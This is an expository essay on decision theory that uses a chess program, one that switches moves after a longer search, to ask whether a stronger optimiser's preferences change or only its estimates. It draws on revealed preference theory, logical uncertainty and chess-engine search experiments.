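# Does a stronger optimiser have different preferences, or is it better at pursuing the same ones?

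## One chess player, two moves and two descriptions

Decision theory studies how agents choose and how they should choose. An agent in this sense is anything that selects among alternatives, such as a shopper, a firm or a chess program. Decision theorists explain an agent's choices by its preferences and beliefs, and they usually take the preferences as given. This is harder to do when the agent gets better at choosing. A stronger optimiser, meaning an agent that does better at a specified goal through more computation or better search, will often choose differently from its weaker version. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether its preferences have changed or it has become better at pursuing the same ones, largely because they mean different things by "preference".

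On LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, a reader of a post on agents' preferences described an agent that favours one move in a certain chess position. With more processing power, or more time to use it, the agent improves at chess and plays a different move there. The reader asked whether the agent's preference had changed, or whether the agent had reduced its epistemic uncertainty (the kind that comes from knowing too little rather than from chance) and become better at achieving the same preference. The post's writer, martinkunev, replied that preferences are "a description of agent behavior" and had therefore changed.

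In the reply, martinkunev also noted that the other reading, that the agent "got better" at achieving its preference, assumes the agent was pursuing a goal all along. martinkunev thought this way of describing behaviour was less general and wanted a better justification for it, but granted that it might be more useful.

### The position in numbers

Suppose a program must choose between two moves, A and B. It assigns a value of 1 to a win and 0 to a draw or loss. After a brief search, it estimates its chance of winning at 0.7 after A and 0.6 after B, so it plays A. With more time to search from the same position, it lowers its estimate for A to 0.1 and keeps B at 0.6, so it plays B.

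| | Chance of winning after A | Chance of winning after B | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short search | 0.7 | 0.6 | A |
| Long search | 0.1 | 0.6 | B |

These figures could have a simple explanation. Move A captures a knight that looks undefended, and the short search counts the extra piece and stops. The longer search goes several moves further and finds that the capture draws the queen away from its king and gives the opponent an attack that usually succeeds. Move B is a quiet move, and searching further reveals nothing new about it.

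In this example, the arrangement of pieces and the history of the game are identical on both occasions, the program uses no random numbers, and only the length of the search differs. The history and the random numbers have to be controlled because either could change the program's move without making it stronger. A chess player can claim a draw when a position comes up for the third time, so a program that is winning may avoid a move it played twice before. Some programs also pick at random between moves they rate about equally.

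### Options, outcomes and two rankings

An option is something the agent can choose now, which here means a legal move. The LessWrong essay *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will…* describes a chess agent that considers only submitting legal moves. It can play superhuman chess, but it will never hack its way out of the game or taunt its opponent, because neither is one of its options.

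An outcome is what results from an option, here a won, drawn or lost game. The program cannot follow the play from each move to the end of the game, so it has to act on beliefs about where each move leads. In decision theory, beliefs come in degrees, and the 0.7 is the program's degree of confidence that A leads to a win. The calculation treats this estimate as a belief, whether or not a chess program literally believes anything.

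A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. The expected utility of an option is then the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent takes each to be. For move A after the short search:

Expected utility of A = (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.7

Since a win counts 1 and any other result counts 0, a move's expected utility equals its estimated chance of winning. These values are just convenient. If the program had scored a win as 10 and any other result as 3, the short search would have given 7.9 for A and 7.2 for B, and the program would still have played A.

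A preference relation ranks the things it covers, so that for any two of them the agent prefers one or is indifferent. The chess program has two such rankings, and ordinary speech calls both "preferences". It ranks outcomes, with a win above draws and losses, which are tied. It also ranks options by their expected utility. After the extra search, the ranking of options reversed, with A going from 0.1 ahead to 0.5 behind. The ranking of outcomes did not change, and a win was still worth 1.

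Lang and van der Torre (2008), in *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, give an example with the same structure. A diner wants to eat a plate of sushi, learns that the fish was old, and no longer wants to. The diner still ranks eating fresh sushi first, not eating second, and eating bad sushi last, but has changed their mind about which of these situations eating would bring about. In decision-theoretic terms, Lang and van der Torre note, the probabilities changed and the utilities of the consequences did not, so the expected utilities of the actions changed. Still, the diner used to prefer eating to not eating and now prefers not eating. Lang and van der Torre call it a complicated question whether the preferences really changed, and say that the answer depends first of all on what one means by "preference".

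Whether a preference has changed may also depend on how finely one describes the alternatives. The diner's ranking flips if the description covers only eating, but not if it also covers freshness. Likewise, an observer who records only the chess program's moves will see a reversal, but one who ranks whole games by their results will not. The diner, however, received news about the fish, whereas the program had the full position and the rules from the start and only calculated further.

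The program can also switch from A to B because someone changes how it scores draws. Suppose the short search estimates that A wins 70 per cent of the time and loses the rest, while B wins 60 per cent and draws the other 40. If a draw counts 0, the same as a loss, the program plays A. Someone then edits the program so that a draw counts 0.5, as it does in most tournaments. A still scores 0.7, but B rises to 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8, so the program plays B. Its estimates are the same, but it now ranks a draw above a loss. Hardly anyone would deny that its preferences changed. Lang and van der Torre give a similar everyday example, a person who tires of a favourite brand of mustard and comes to like another. The dispute is over the program that was not edited and only searched for longer.

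The program produced its estimates by search. It tries a move, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those replies. The possibilities multiply so fast that it must usually stop long before the game would end. Where it stops, it uses an evaluation function, a quick estimate of how good a position is. An agent's compute budget is the amount of search or calculation it may do before it must choose.

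Russek and colleagues (2025), writing in *Cognitive Science*, treat a human chess player as deciding at each turn both which move to play and how much computation to use to find it. They report that players think longer in positions where extra computation helps more. In the running example, an outsider sets the computation budget, which separates the choice of how long to think from the choice of move.

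### Three ways of getting stronger

The reader on LessWrong described an agent that becomes better at chess because it gets more compute and more optimisation. That description fits several quite different histories.

The simplest way to make an optimiser stronger is to let the same program search for longer, as in the running example. The code, the evaluation function and the value of a win all stay the same. The change is also easy to undo. With the original search time, the same history and no random numbers, the program will play A again.

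A programmer can instead improve the search method without giving the program more time. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard technique in game programs, skips lines of play that cannot affect the final choice given what the search has already found, so the program can look further ahead in the same time. This changes the code that searches for good moves, but the programmer can leave the evaluation function and the value of a win unchanged.

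With further training, it is harder to separate an engine's goal from its skill. Many modern engines contain a neural network, a large set of numbers that training adjusts over a great many games. In Leela Chess Zero, for example, the network takes in a position and produces a probability for every legal move, and the engine's search uses those probabilities to decide which moves to explore. More training changes numbers throughout the network, so the engine may consider different moves, judge positions differently, or both. The training procedure can still treat a win as the best result, but nobody has labelled separate parts of the network as goal and skill.

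The support for the claim that "the preference stayed the same" differs between these histories. After a longer search, the program is still identical line for line. After a change of method, the support comes from the lines that the programmer left alone. After training there may be no such lines, so the claim needs an argument about what the network was aiming at before and what it aims at now.

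### What depends on the answer

An observer who knows that the program prefers A to B in this position can predict its move very reliably, including the error, if the position comes back with the same history and the same search budget. To predict its moves in other positions, the observer has to add assumptions about what those positions have in common. An observer who takes the program to be trying to win can predict that, with more time, it will tend to shift towards moves that win more often, even in positions that nobody has yet seen. But this observer also needs an estimate of the program's skill. Anyone who assumed that the program was trying to win and played perfectly would have wrongly predicted B for the short search.

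The answer also matters for judging whether an improved agent has kept its goals. If a preference is a pattern of choice, any improvement that changes a move also changes a preference, so requiring the agent to keep all its preferences would rule out nearly every improvement. If a preference is a goal, the agent could change most of its moves and keep its preferences intact, but checking this would require finding out what the goal was.

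martinkunev has a particular reason to care about this, which concerns AI systems more capable than a chess program. Goal-directedness, the reply on LessWrong argues, leads towards instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means, such as gathering resources. It also leads away from corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. People who want corrigible systems would then do well to question the assumption that an agent must be pursuing a goal.

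The two descriptions differ on whether A was a mistake. If the program's preference was to win, A was a mistake by the program's own standard, and the long search gives an estimated size of 0.5 for it, the difference between 0.6 and 0.1. The program misjudged the value of A but chose correctly given that estimate, since 0.7 is more than 0.6. If its preference was whatever it was disposed to play, it acted on its preference both times. An observer can still call A a bad move, but only by a standard the observer supplies, such as the result of the game.

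The program's switch from A to B can be described in two ways. On the first description, its preference changed. It used to prefer A to B in this position and now prefers B to A, and the word "preference" refers to nothing beyond that ranking. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed something similar in 1938. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sought to define preference in terms of choice and so do without mental states. On the second description, the program preferred winning all along and still does. It had a poor estimate of which move would serve that preference, and a longer search corrected the estimate. Both descriptions fit every number in the table, since both allow that a win counted 1 throughout and that the ranking of the moves reversed.

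## How more computation changes a choice

Extra search can change which move a chess program plays even though the program still scores a win as 1 and every other result as 0. In the running example, the extra search changed the move by revising an estimate. A longer search can also find a move that the shorter search never examined. And if an agent chooses partly at random, extra calculation can make it choose the option it already rates highest more reliably.

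### How often a longer search changes the move

Most chess programs search in stages. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the usual technique, iterative deepening. The program starts with a very shallow search, then searches one ply deeper each time (a ply is a single move by one player) until time runs out. It then plays the best move found so far. A researcher can easily count how often the best move changes by recording it after every stage.

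In "CRAFTY Goes Deep" (1997), Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn measured how often Hyatt's chess program Crafty found a new best move as it searched deeper. Heinz repeated the experiment with the program DarkThought in "DarkThought Goes Deep" (1999), searching 343 test positions to 14 plies each. At depths of 11 to 14 plies, both programs still found a new best move in about 16 per cent of searches. Heinz saw no conclusive trend towards fewer changes at greater depths, although DarkThought's rate of 13.7 per cent at the fourteenth ply was a possible sign of one.

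Steenhuisen (2005) used the chess program Crafty to search up to 20 plies deep, and searched a set of 4,500 opening positions to 18 plies. The chance of finding a new best move fell exponentially with depth, and it fell faster in positions closer to the end of the game.

Many of these changes matter little. In a companion page, *Experimental Results*, Heinz explains that a program often returns to the move it favoured two or three plies earlier, usually because several good moves have nearly equal scores and their order keeps changing. But 30 to 50 per cent of the new best moves were what Heinz calls "fresh ideas", moves that had not been best at any earlier depth.

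Chess engines that all try to win can agree less as they search deeper. In the TalkChess thread *How often does an engine change is best move?*, casaschi asked programmers about agreement between engines, and Antonio Torrecillas replied with a test of three engines on 10,000 positions. They agreed on the move in 39.5 per cent of positions at depth 1 and in only 19.8 per cent at depth 6. Torrecillas noted that recaptures and the evaluation function dominate the result at depth 1. The test stopped at six plies, and the engines may well converge again at the depths they would use in a real game.

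In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small neural-network engine and measured its search in visits, each of which follows one line of play to a new position and evaluates it. Increasing the search from 600 visits to 10,000, about seventeen times as many, changed the engine's move in 27.6 per cent of positions. This figure cannot be compared directly with the older rates for a single ply, because visits and plies are different units.

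Braun's final network also shows how much strength search alone can add. It had an Elo rating of 1,658 when it played from its initial output without search, and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent takes about three-quarters of the game points. Training had finished before both tests, so the network's parameters were the same in each.

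### Learning what already follows

After the short search in the running example, the program had not yet worked out that capturing the knight would expose its king to attack, although the position and the rules already implied it. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what an agent already knows, and thinking alone can reduce it. The 0.7 may also partly reflect ordinary uncertainty about how a fallible opponent would reply, which calculation could not fully remove.

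Standard decision theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. A Bayesian agent holds degrees of belief that obey the axioms of probability, and it revises them on new evidence. The axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1 and require that a statement be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. An agent that met these conditions would be logically omniscient, meaning it would already be certain of everything its knowledge implies. If it knew the rules of chess, it would know at once whether White can force a win, and it would learn nothing by thinking further.

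In 1967, L. J. Savage, the statistician behind the best-known version of this theory, observed that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would need to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the bet could win. Most people would just give each of the ten digits a probability of one in ten. This seems sensible, but it violates the axioms, because the digit's value is a mathematical fact.

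The philosopher Ian Hacking answered Savage the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He replaced logical possibility with possibility for a particular person. Roughly, a statement is possible for someone if they do not know it to be false, and a person can know two things without knowing what follows from them together. This changes a well-known argument for the axioms, that anyone who violates them will accept a set of bets that loses money in every possible case. All ten values of the digit are possible for someone who has not computed it, so bets at one in ten do not lose in every possible case. Computing the digit rules out nine values, and the probabilities change accordingly.

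Hacking's proposal lets the chess program learn by calculating. The program had not ruled out that the capture simply won a knight until it ran the long search. But the proposal gives little guidance on how confident an agent should be before it finishes the calculation. An agent could give a statement a probability of 0.9 and one of its consequences 0.2 if it had not noticed that the second followed from the first.

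The statistician I. J. Good called a probability "evolving", and later "dynamic", if it can change through thinking alone, without new empirical evidence. Chess was one of his main examples. A player with unlimited calculation could settle whether a position is a forced win. Real players have to act long before that, so they judge how likely the position is to be won and revise the judgement as they analyse. The program's 0.7 and 0.1 are dynamic probabilities in this sense.

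*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a standard for judging how such probabilities develop. Its algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about the outputs of long computations, and refines them day by day. The standard comes from an analogy with a stock market, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains briefly. Each statement is a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the algorithm gives a statement a probability of 50 per cent, it will buy or sell the share for 50 cents.

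Very roughly, this approach counts a reasoner as good if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently, and that risks only a limited amount, can earn unlimited profits from the reasoner's prices over time. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "this digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents for one digit after another. If sevens turn up about a tenth of the time, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling those shares day after day. To avoid this, the reasoner must learn to make the one-in-ten bet that broke the axioms in Savage's example, pricing the shares near 10 cents even for digits it has no time to compute. *Logical Induction* proves a general result of this kind for sequences that look random to an efficient observer.

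The guarantee concerns the long run, so a reasoner can meet the standard and still assign a poor probability to any particular statement today. Meeting the standard therefore does not show that 0.7 was a reasonable estimate for A after a short search. The standard still gives a precise way to treat calculation as learning. Anyone who explains the switch from A to B by a change in the program's beliefs needs something like this, because a rational agent in the strict Bayesian sense would have had nothing left to learn from calculation.

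### Finding a move the short search never considered

Suppose instead that the longer search confirms both estimates, 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, but also examines a third move, C, and estimates its chance of winning at 0.9. The program now plays C. Its earlier estimates for A and B still appear correct, and its only mistake was not considering C.

A selective search can easily miss a move like C. Braun's engine, like Leela Chess Zero, uses its network's move probabilities to choose which moves to search. An unvisited move gets a bonus of 1.5 times its probability times the square root of the number of visits so far. If the network gives C a probability of 0.01, the bonus is 0.15 after 100 visits and 1.5 after 10,000. A short search may therefore spend all its visits on A and B, but a long one will eventually try C.

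*Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) found that when an engine searched only 10 positions, it tended to give moves that people call brilliant a lower chance of winning than other moves. Its estimate for them rose as it searched more. The effect was stronger with a network trained to play like a human.

When the program ranks C above A, it has a new preference in the sense that it did not have this ranking before. But it still ranks A above B, and would still play A if C were illegal. Its utility function already covered C, which leads to wins, draws and losses like any other move, so the program only needed an estimate for C to rank it.

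In a more radical kind of discovery, which economists and philosophers call growing awareness, the agent had no conception of the new possibility beforehand. A chess program can list every legal move even if it does not examine them, but many agents cannot list all their options. *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the board game *The Settlers of Catan*, in which players trade resources. A player can offer clay for wood now and promise wheat later on almost any condition, so the number of possible trades has no limit. Players have to work with part of the game tree and extend it when someone makes an offer they had not foreseen.

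Cadilhac and colleagues argue that discoveries can also overturn old preferences. They describe a diner who prefers fish to soup and has never heard of turmeric. She then has a delicious soup, learns that it contains turmeric, and now prefers soup with turmeric to fish. They argue that this does more than extend her old ranking, because she used to rank every outcome with fish above every outcome with soup.

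Whether the diner's old ranking changed depends on how the meals are described. In Cadilhac and colleagues' example, she still prefers fish when turmeric is not available. If soup with turmeric and soup without it count as different meals, she ranked fish above plain soup before and still does, and only her ranking of turmeric soup is new. Lang and van der Torre made the same point about the sushi. But the diner could not have described the meals this way beforehand, because she had no concept of turmeric. Cadilhac and colleagues hold that people cannot desire something they have no idea of. On that view, she had no hidden preference for turmeric soup before she learned of turmeric.

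In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that an agent that discovers a new possibility should make room for it among its beliefs without changing the relative probabilities of the events it already knew about. If rain was twice as likely as snow, it remains twice as likely after the agent learns that hail exists. The agent's attitudes to risk over familiar outcomes also stay the same. The discovery of C fits this pattern, but the diner fits it only under the finer description of her meals.

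### Choosing less randomly

Some agents do not always take the option they rate highest. A common model of this is the Boltzmann rule, which comes from statistical physics:

P(a) is proportional to exp(βV(a))

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, V(a) is the value the agent assigns to it, and β measures how closely the agent's choices follow its values. At β = 0 the agent picks each option equally often, whatever the values. As β grows, it picks the best option more and more reliably. With two moves, the ratio of their probabilities depends only on β and the gap in value. For A at 0.7 and B at 0.6 it is exp(0.1β), which gives:

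| β | Chance of playing A | Chance of playing B | Average estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.650 |
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.652 |
| 10 | 73% | 27% | 0.673 |
| 50 | 99% | 1% | 0.699 |

By its own estimates, the agent does better with each row, so it is becoming a stronger optimiser. But its ratings of the moves stay at 0.7 and 0.6 throughout.

More computation can have the same effect as raising β. Suppose an agent at β = 10 compares A and B by a noisy process and favours A 73 per cent of the time. If it makes the comparison three times independently and goes with the majority, it will choose A about 82 per cent of the time, as it would with a single comparison at a β of about 15.

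Models of human players contain similar parameters. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), a blog post about predicting chess moves, gives each move a weight that shrinks exponentially as its value falls further below the best move's. A lower value of the parameter s means the player is better at noticing small differences in value, and a higher value of c means the player is better at avoiding large errors. Either change makes inferior moves less likely. If c is 1 and the values need no rescaling, the weight has the form of the Boltzmann rule, with 1/s in place of β.

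Some noisy agents may have unstable beliefs, so that they believe for a moment that B is better, and extra comparisons steady those beliefs. But an agent can also keep fixed estimates and choose at random, with probabilities based on those estimates. Braun's engine, for example, has a "temperature" setting that determines how strongly its choice of move in training games favours the move the search visited most. At a lower temperature, it plays that move more often after exactly the same search.

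An agent's choices can change even when its preferences and its uncertainty stay the same. The reader on LessWrong asked only whether the agent's preference had changed or its uncertainty had shrunk. An agent whose β rises from 1 to 50 plays B far less often, although it ranks the outcomes in the same order and makes the same estimates of where each move leads. It has become more reliable at choosing the move it estimates to be best. Choices alone may not reveal this, because multiplying every value by ten has the same effect on them as multiplying β by ten.

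A rising β can never make the less valued move the more frequent one, so it cannot turn an agent that usually plays A into one that usually plays B. But it can mislead someone who sees only a few moves, because an agent at β = 1 could easily play B once, then play A after β rises, and appear to have reversed its preference. The program in the running example uses no random numbers, so its switch needs a different explanation.

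### What further search is worth

Before it searches further, an agent can estimate whether the result is likely to be worth the time. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in 1991. They treated each computation as an action that takes time and is useful because it might lead to a better choice.

Suppose the program currently puts A at 0.7 and B at 0.6. It expects that further search has a 0.2 chance of lowering A to 0.1 and a 0.8 chance of raising it to 0.85, and that B will stay at 0.6. If it stops now, it plays A, with an expected value of 0.7. If it searches, it will play whichever move then looks better:

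- With probability 0.2, A falls to 0.1 and the program plays B, worth 0.6.
- With probability 0.8, A rises to 0.85 and the program plays A, worth 0.85.

Expected value after searching = (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.85) = 0.80

The search is therefore worth doing if its drawbacks reduce the chance of winning by less than 0.10. In the running example, the program got the less likely result, which put A at 0.1, and switched to B.

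The search helps only because the program can switch from A to B. If it had to play A regardless, its expected value after the search would still be (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.8 × 0.85) = 0.70. Playing B instead gains 0.5 in the bad case, which happens a fifth of the time, so being able to switch adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 to the expected value. If the bad result had lowered A only to 0.65, the program would have played A either way and the search would have added nothing.

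The net value of a computation is the average value of the best option after it, minus the value of the best option now and the value of the time and resources the computation uses. Good proved a closely related theorem in 1967, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. If looking at evidence uses no time or resources, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking before it decides, and expects to do better if the evidence might change its choice. This is because the agent can still take the option it favours now, whatever the evidence turns out to be, and sometimes it will find a better one.

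Good's theorem is about evidence from the world and assumes an ideal Bayesian agent, which would have no need to calculate. To apply it to search, we have to assume that the program's estimates are unbiased, meaning that its current estimate equals the average of the estimates it might reach later, and that those later estimates are reliable guides to the moves' value. The example satisfies the first condition, since the possible results for A average exactly 0.70. An ideal Bayesian agent meets both conditions according to its own beliefs, but a chess program is not guaranteed to meet either.

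When the estimates are wrong, more search can make play worse. Suppose move A really wins 70 per cent of the time and move B 60 per cent, but a longer search reaches positions that the evaluation function underrates, which lowers the estimate for A to 50 per cent. The program then switches to B, and its real chance of winning falls by 10 percentage points. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a real case from odds chess, where the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. An engine playing without its queen won 35.25 per cent of games against a fixed opponent when it searched 800 positions per move. With more search, its win rate fell to 25.40 per cent, as it came to play more like engines built for ordinary chess. This is probably because a deep search chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply well, whereas a player without a queen has to rely on the opponent's mistakes.

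In *Why does stockfish move quality increase non monotonically with increasing depth* (2022), Evan Russek, who led the study of thinking time in the previous section, reported another case: the leading chess engine Stockfish 14.1 chose worse moves at depth 3 than at depth 1, as judged by a search to depth 18. Another user had the two settings play 1,000 games. Depth 3 won 423 and lost 463, a difference within the margin of error. In the previous version, depth 3 had won by 564 to 337, and the user traced the reversal to a single change in the code. In the newer version, depth 4 easily beat depth 1. A longer search makes a program a stronger optimiser only if it serves the program's goal better, and at these very shallow depths it may not have.

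The drawback of a computation is usually the time it takes. In a timed game, a player who spends five minutes on one move has five minutes less for the rest and can lose by running out of time. In the example, a search that reduced the program's later chances by 0.04 would be worth making, and one that reduced them by 0.12 would not. Human players seem to take the benefit of thinking into account. Russek and colleagues estimated that benefit in a position by comparing the moves that Stockfish chose at depths 1 and 15. Across more than 12 million games, stronger players matched their thinking time to this estimate more closely than weaker players did.

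More thought does not help a player choose between two equally good moves, since it does not matter which one they pick. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) compared strong players' thinking time in fast online games with the gap between the two best moves, as measured by an engine. Thinking time peaked when the gap was about a tenth of a pawn. This fits the formula, since a gap of that size is hard to see but still matters a little.

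Working out the value of a computation also takes computation, so an agent that tried to do it perfectly might never move. Russell and Wefald used approximations. One values each step of search as if the agent had to choose immediately afterwards. This avoids much of the calculation but can stop a search too early. If the attack on the king appears only five plies further on, A will still look just as good after one more ply. The program would assign that ply no value, stop searching, and take the knight.

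## Preference as a pattern of choice

On the behaviourist account, a preference is a pattern in what an agent chooses. martinkunev relied on a version of this account when replying that the chess player's preferences had changed. The most developed version is the economists' theory of revealed preference, which began as an account of shoppers' choices. An observer can record what a shopper buys and at what price, but not how much satisfaction the shopper gets from it.

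### From purchases to utility functions

In the 1930s, economists explained what people buy by assuming that each person ranks bundles of goods, and they represented the ranking with a utility function. Many thought nobody could measure utility. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed dropping utility and deriving the laws of consumer demand from conditions on purchases alone (Beck, 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*).

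His main condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a shopper who buys one bundle when they could have afforded another never buys the other when they could afford the first. Suppose apples and oranges cost £1 each, and a shopper with £10 buys six apples and four oranges. Four apples and five oranges would have cost £9, so the shopper passed that bundle over. Apples then rise to £2, and the shopper, who now has £13, buys four apples and five oranges. This obeys the axiom, because the earlier bundle now costs £16. If oranges had risen to £2 instead, both bundles would have cost £14, and the shopper would have broken the axiom by buying four apples and five oranges with £14.

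Samuelson's weak axiom compares bundles two at a time, so it can allow a loop in which a shopper picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added a condition that rules out such loops, and showed that a shopper who meets it buys as if maximising a utility function. The weak axiom left out one restriction that utility theory places on demand, and in 1938 Samuelson doubted that it mattered. After Houthakker's proof, Beck notes, Samuelson said he had always wanted a theory with the same implications as utility theory.

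Houthakker had proved that a utility function exists. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct one from a finite list of purchases. His method gives each purchase i a utility uᵢ and a positive rate λᵢ for converting money into utility. For every pair of purchases i and j, it requires:

uᵢ − uⱼ ≤ λⱼ × (cost of bundle i − cost of bundle j, both at the prices of purchase j)

At the shopper's first prices, the second bundle costs £1 less than the first, so u₂ − u₁ ≤ −λ₁. When apples cost £2, the first bundle costs £3 more than the second, so u₁ − u₂ ≤ 3λ₂. With both rates, λ₁ and λ₂, set to 1, the utilities u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 1 satisfy both conditions. When oranges cost £2 instead, the bundles cost the same and the second condition becomes u₁ − u₂ ≤ 0. But the first condition still requires u₁ > u₂, so no utility function that ranks more fruit above less can fit the purchases.

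Methods like this came from a programme intended to remove utility from economics, but they are now used to derive utility functions. Economists fit a utility function to observed choices, then use it to predict choices from new sets of options.

Beck separates this research programme from two claims that share its name. The first is that economists should study only what people choose and ignore interviews and brain scans. The second is that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice. An economist can use Afriat's method and reject both claims.

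Only the claim that preferences are patterns of choice bears on whether the chess program's preference changed. Its defenders usually limit it to economics, so an economist who holds it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean something about her state of mind. Dietrich and List (2016) reject the claim in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. They think preferences are as real as electrons, which scientists also cannot observe directly.

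### The weak axiom in the chess position

A chess program faces no prices, but it chooses one option from a set. In this setting, an agent prefers x to y if it never chooses y when x is available. Under the weak axiom, if the agent ever chooses x when y is available, it never chooses y when x is available.

The program could have played either A or B both times, and it played A after the short search and B after the long one. These choices break the axiom, and by the definition the program prefers neither move to the other. A behaviourist could call the program inconsistent, but it played the move it rated highest each time, and there are at least three ways a behaviourist could describe its choices as consistent.

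### Three verdicts on the stronger player

The simplest way is to keep a separate record for each compute budget. With a short search the program always plays A in this position, and with a long search it always plays B. Each record satisfies the axiom and defines its own preference, so the preference changed when the budget did. This is martinkunev's answer, and it requires no theory of how the program works. But it makes preferences very changeable, because at the rate Crafty and DarkThought found new best moves, each extra ply would change a preference in roughly one position in six. When a program went back to a move it had favoured two plies earlier, its preference would have changed back.

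A behaviourist can also treat the compute budget as part of the circumstances. The program then has had one conditional preference all along, for A over B after a short search and for B over A after a long one, so its preferences haven't changed. martinkunev's original post gives this reading some support. In it, martinkunev discusses a chess program that plays different moves when the same position comes up twice, and suggests that the observer's description has left something out, such as the history of the game or the state of a random-number generator. Adding the missing detail makes the preferences consistent. The compute budget could be another missing detail, in which case the method in the post leads to the opposite verdict from martinkunev's reply.

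However, this method can describe any change in choices as a single constant preference. The post also describes an agent that chooses between rock, paper and scissors by the clock, preferring rock to paper at one second and paper to rock at the next. If the time counts as part of the circumstances, no situation ever recurs and no series of choices can violate the weak axiom. The person who tired of a brand of mustard would have had one constant preference, for the old brand until a certain date and the new one afterwards. The program that someone edited to count a draw as 0.5 would also have had one, for A before the edit and B after it.

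To avoid this, the behaviourist has to count the budget, but not the edit, as a circumstance. The natural reason is that the edit changed what the program was trying to achieve, but this appeals to a goal. A programmer can reverse the edit as easily as a change of budget, so reversibility doesn't distinguish them either. The behaviourist could let observers count whatever they find useful as a circumstance, but then two observers with different purposes could disagree about whether a preference had changed without either being wrong.

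The remaining way is to describe the options as the agent sees them. Dietrich and List give the example of a polite guest who never takes the largest piece of cake, but takes the second largest. The guest takes the medium piece when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small piece when offered only the medium and the small. These choices break the weak axiom if the options are described as "medium" and "small", but not if they are described as "the largest piece on offer" and "the second largest".

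We can also describe the chess moves by the program's estimate of its chance of winning after each one. After the short search, it chose a 0.7 chance over a 0.6 chance, and after the long search, it chose a 0.6 chance over a 0.1 chance. It chose the higher chance both times, so under this description its preference didn't change.

By the same method, the edited program's preference did change. The edit left the program's estimates alone, so it saw the same two options before and after, but it chose A before the edit and B after it. Describing options as the agent sees them therefore counts a new way of scoring draws as a change of preference, but not a longer search. Keeping a separate record for each budget counts both as changes of preference, and treating everything as part of the circumstances counts neither.

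### The argument from belief

Describing options this way requires knowing what the agent believes. Critics of revealed preference theory, notably the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman, have long argued that the theory must take beliefs into account. Beck illustrates the argument with Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado. An observer who concludes that Sam prefers to eat wasabi will probably be wrong about what she does next time. Likewise, an observer who concludes from the short search that the program prefers to capture the knight will be wrong about its move after a long search.

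The same problem appears in models that represent beliefs and preferences separately. In the running example, the utility function determines a move only in combination with the program's estimates. If a preference were just a pattern of choice, the utility function alone should be enough. Beck points out that models of consumer choice usually avoid the difficulty by assuming that shoppers have all the relevant information. That assumption may be reasonable for someone buying apples, but not for a chess program, which searches because it has not yet worked out where its moves lead.

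A behaviourist might reply that beliefs are part of the circumstances in which someone chooses. The philosopher Christopher Clarke has argued that "preference" is a technical term in economics, so it need not be related to belief in the way that common sense assumes. A preference for falafel over kebab could then mean choosing falafel when one believes it is falafel. Francesco Guala rejected this reply because it brings back the psychological concepts that behaviourists wanted to eliminate. Behaviourists cannot easily define beliefs by behaviour either, since inferring someone's beliefs from their choices requires knowing their preferences.

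Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that the theory must refer to the agent's beliefs, but only to describe the options. She calls this "limited mentalism" and sets two conditions on the description. It must fit the agent's beliefs about what its actions are and what they lead to, if those beliefs are consistent. It must also include any perceived feature without which the agent would choose differently. Under these conditions, Sam counts as having chosen a spoonful of avocado. Thoma argues that preferences can still be patterns of choice, because the theory takes no position on what motivates the agent.

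Even so, this concedes a lot to the other side. An observer can no longer infer the program's preferences from its moves alone and has to find out its estimates too, for instance by opening its search log. This also leads to the conclusion that the reader on LessWrong suggested, that the program's estimates changed and its preference did not. The two sides still disagree about whether "it takes the higher chance of winning" describes something inside the program that produces its moves, or only summarises them.

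Some of this concession is hard for anyone to avoid. The blog post *What are our options? (again)* gives the example of Bob, who correctly suspects that a button is a light switch. He can turn on the light by pressing it, but because he is unsure, decision theory should also consider what happens if the button does something else. "Turning on the light by pressing the button" should therefore not count as one of his options. For the same reason, "winning by playing B" is not an option for the chess program, even if B would win.

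Thoma's requirement of consistent beliefs is also a problem for an agent that is still calculating. After the short search, the program has not yet found the attack on its king that the position allows. If "consistent" means that the program's beliefs must not conflict with anything that follows from them, the requirement may exclude this kind of case. A weaker reading, in the spirit of Hacking's personal possibility, would require only that the program has not detected a conflict, so the program would qualify.

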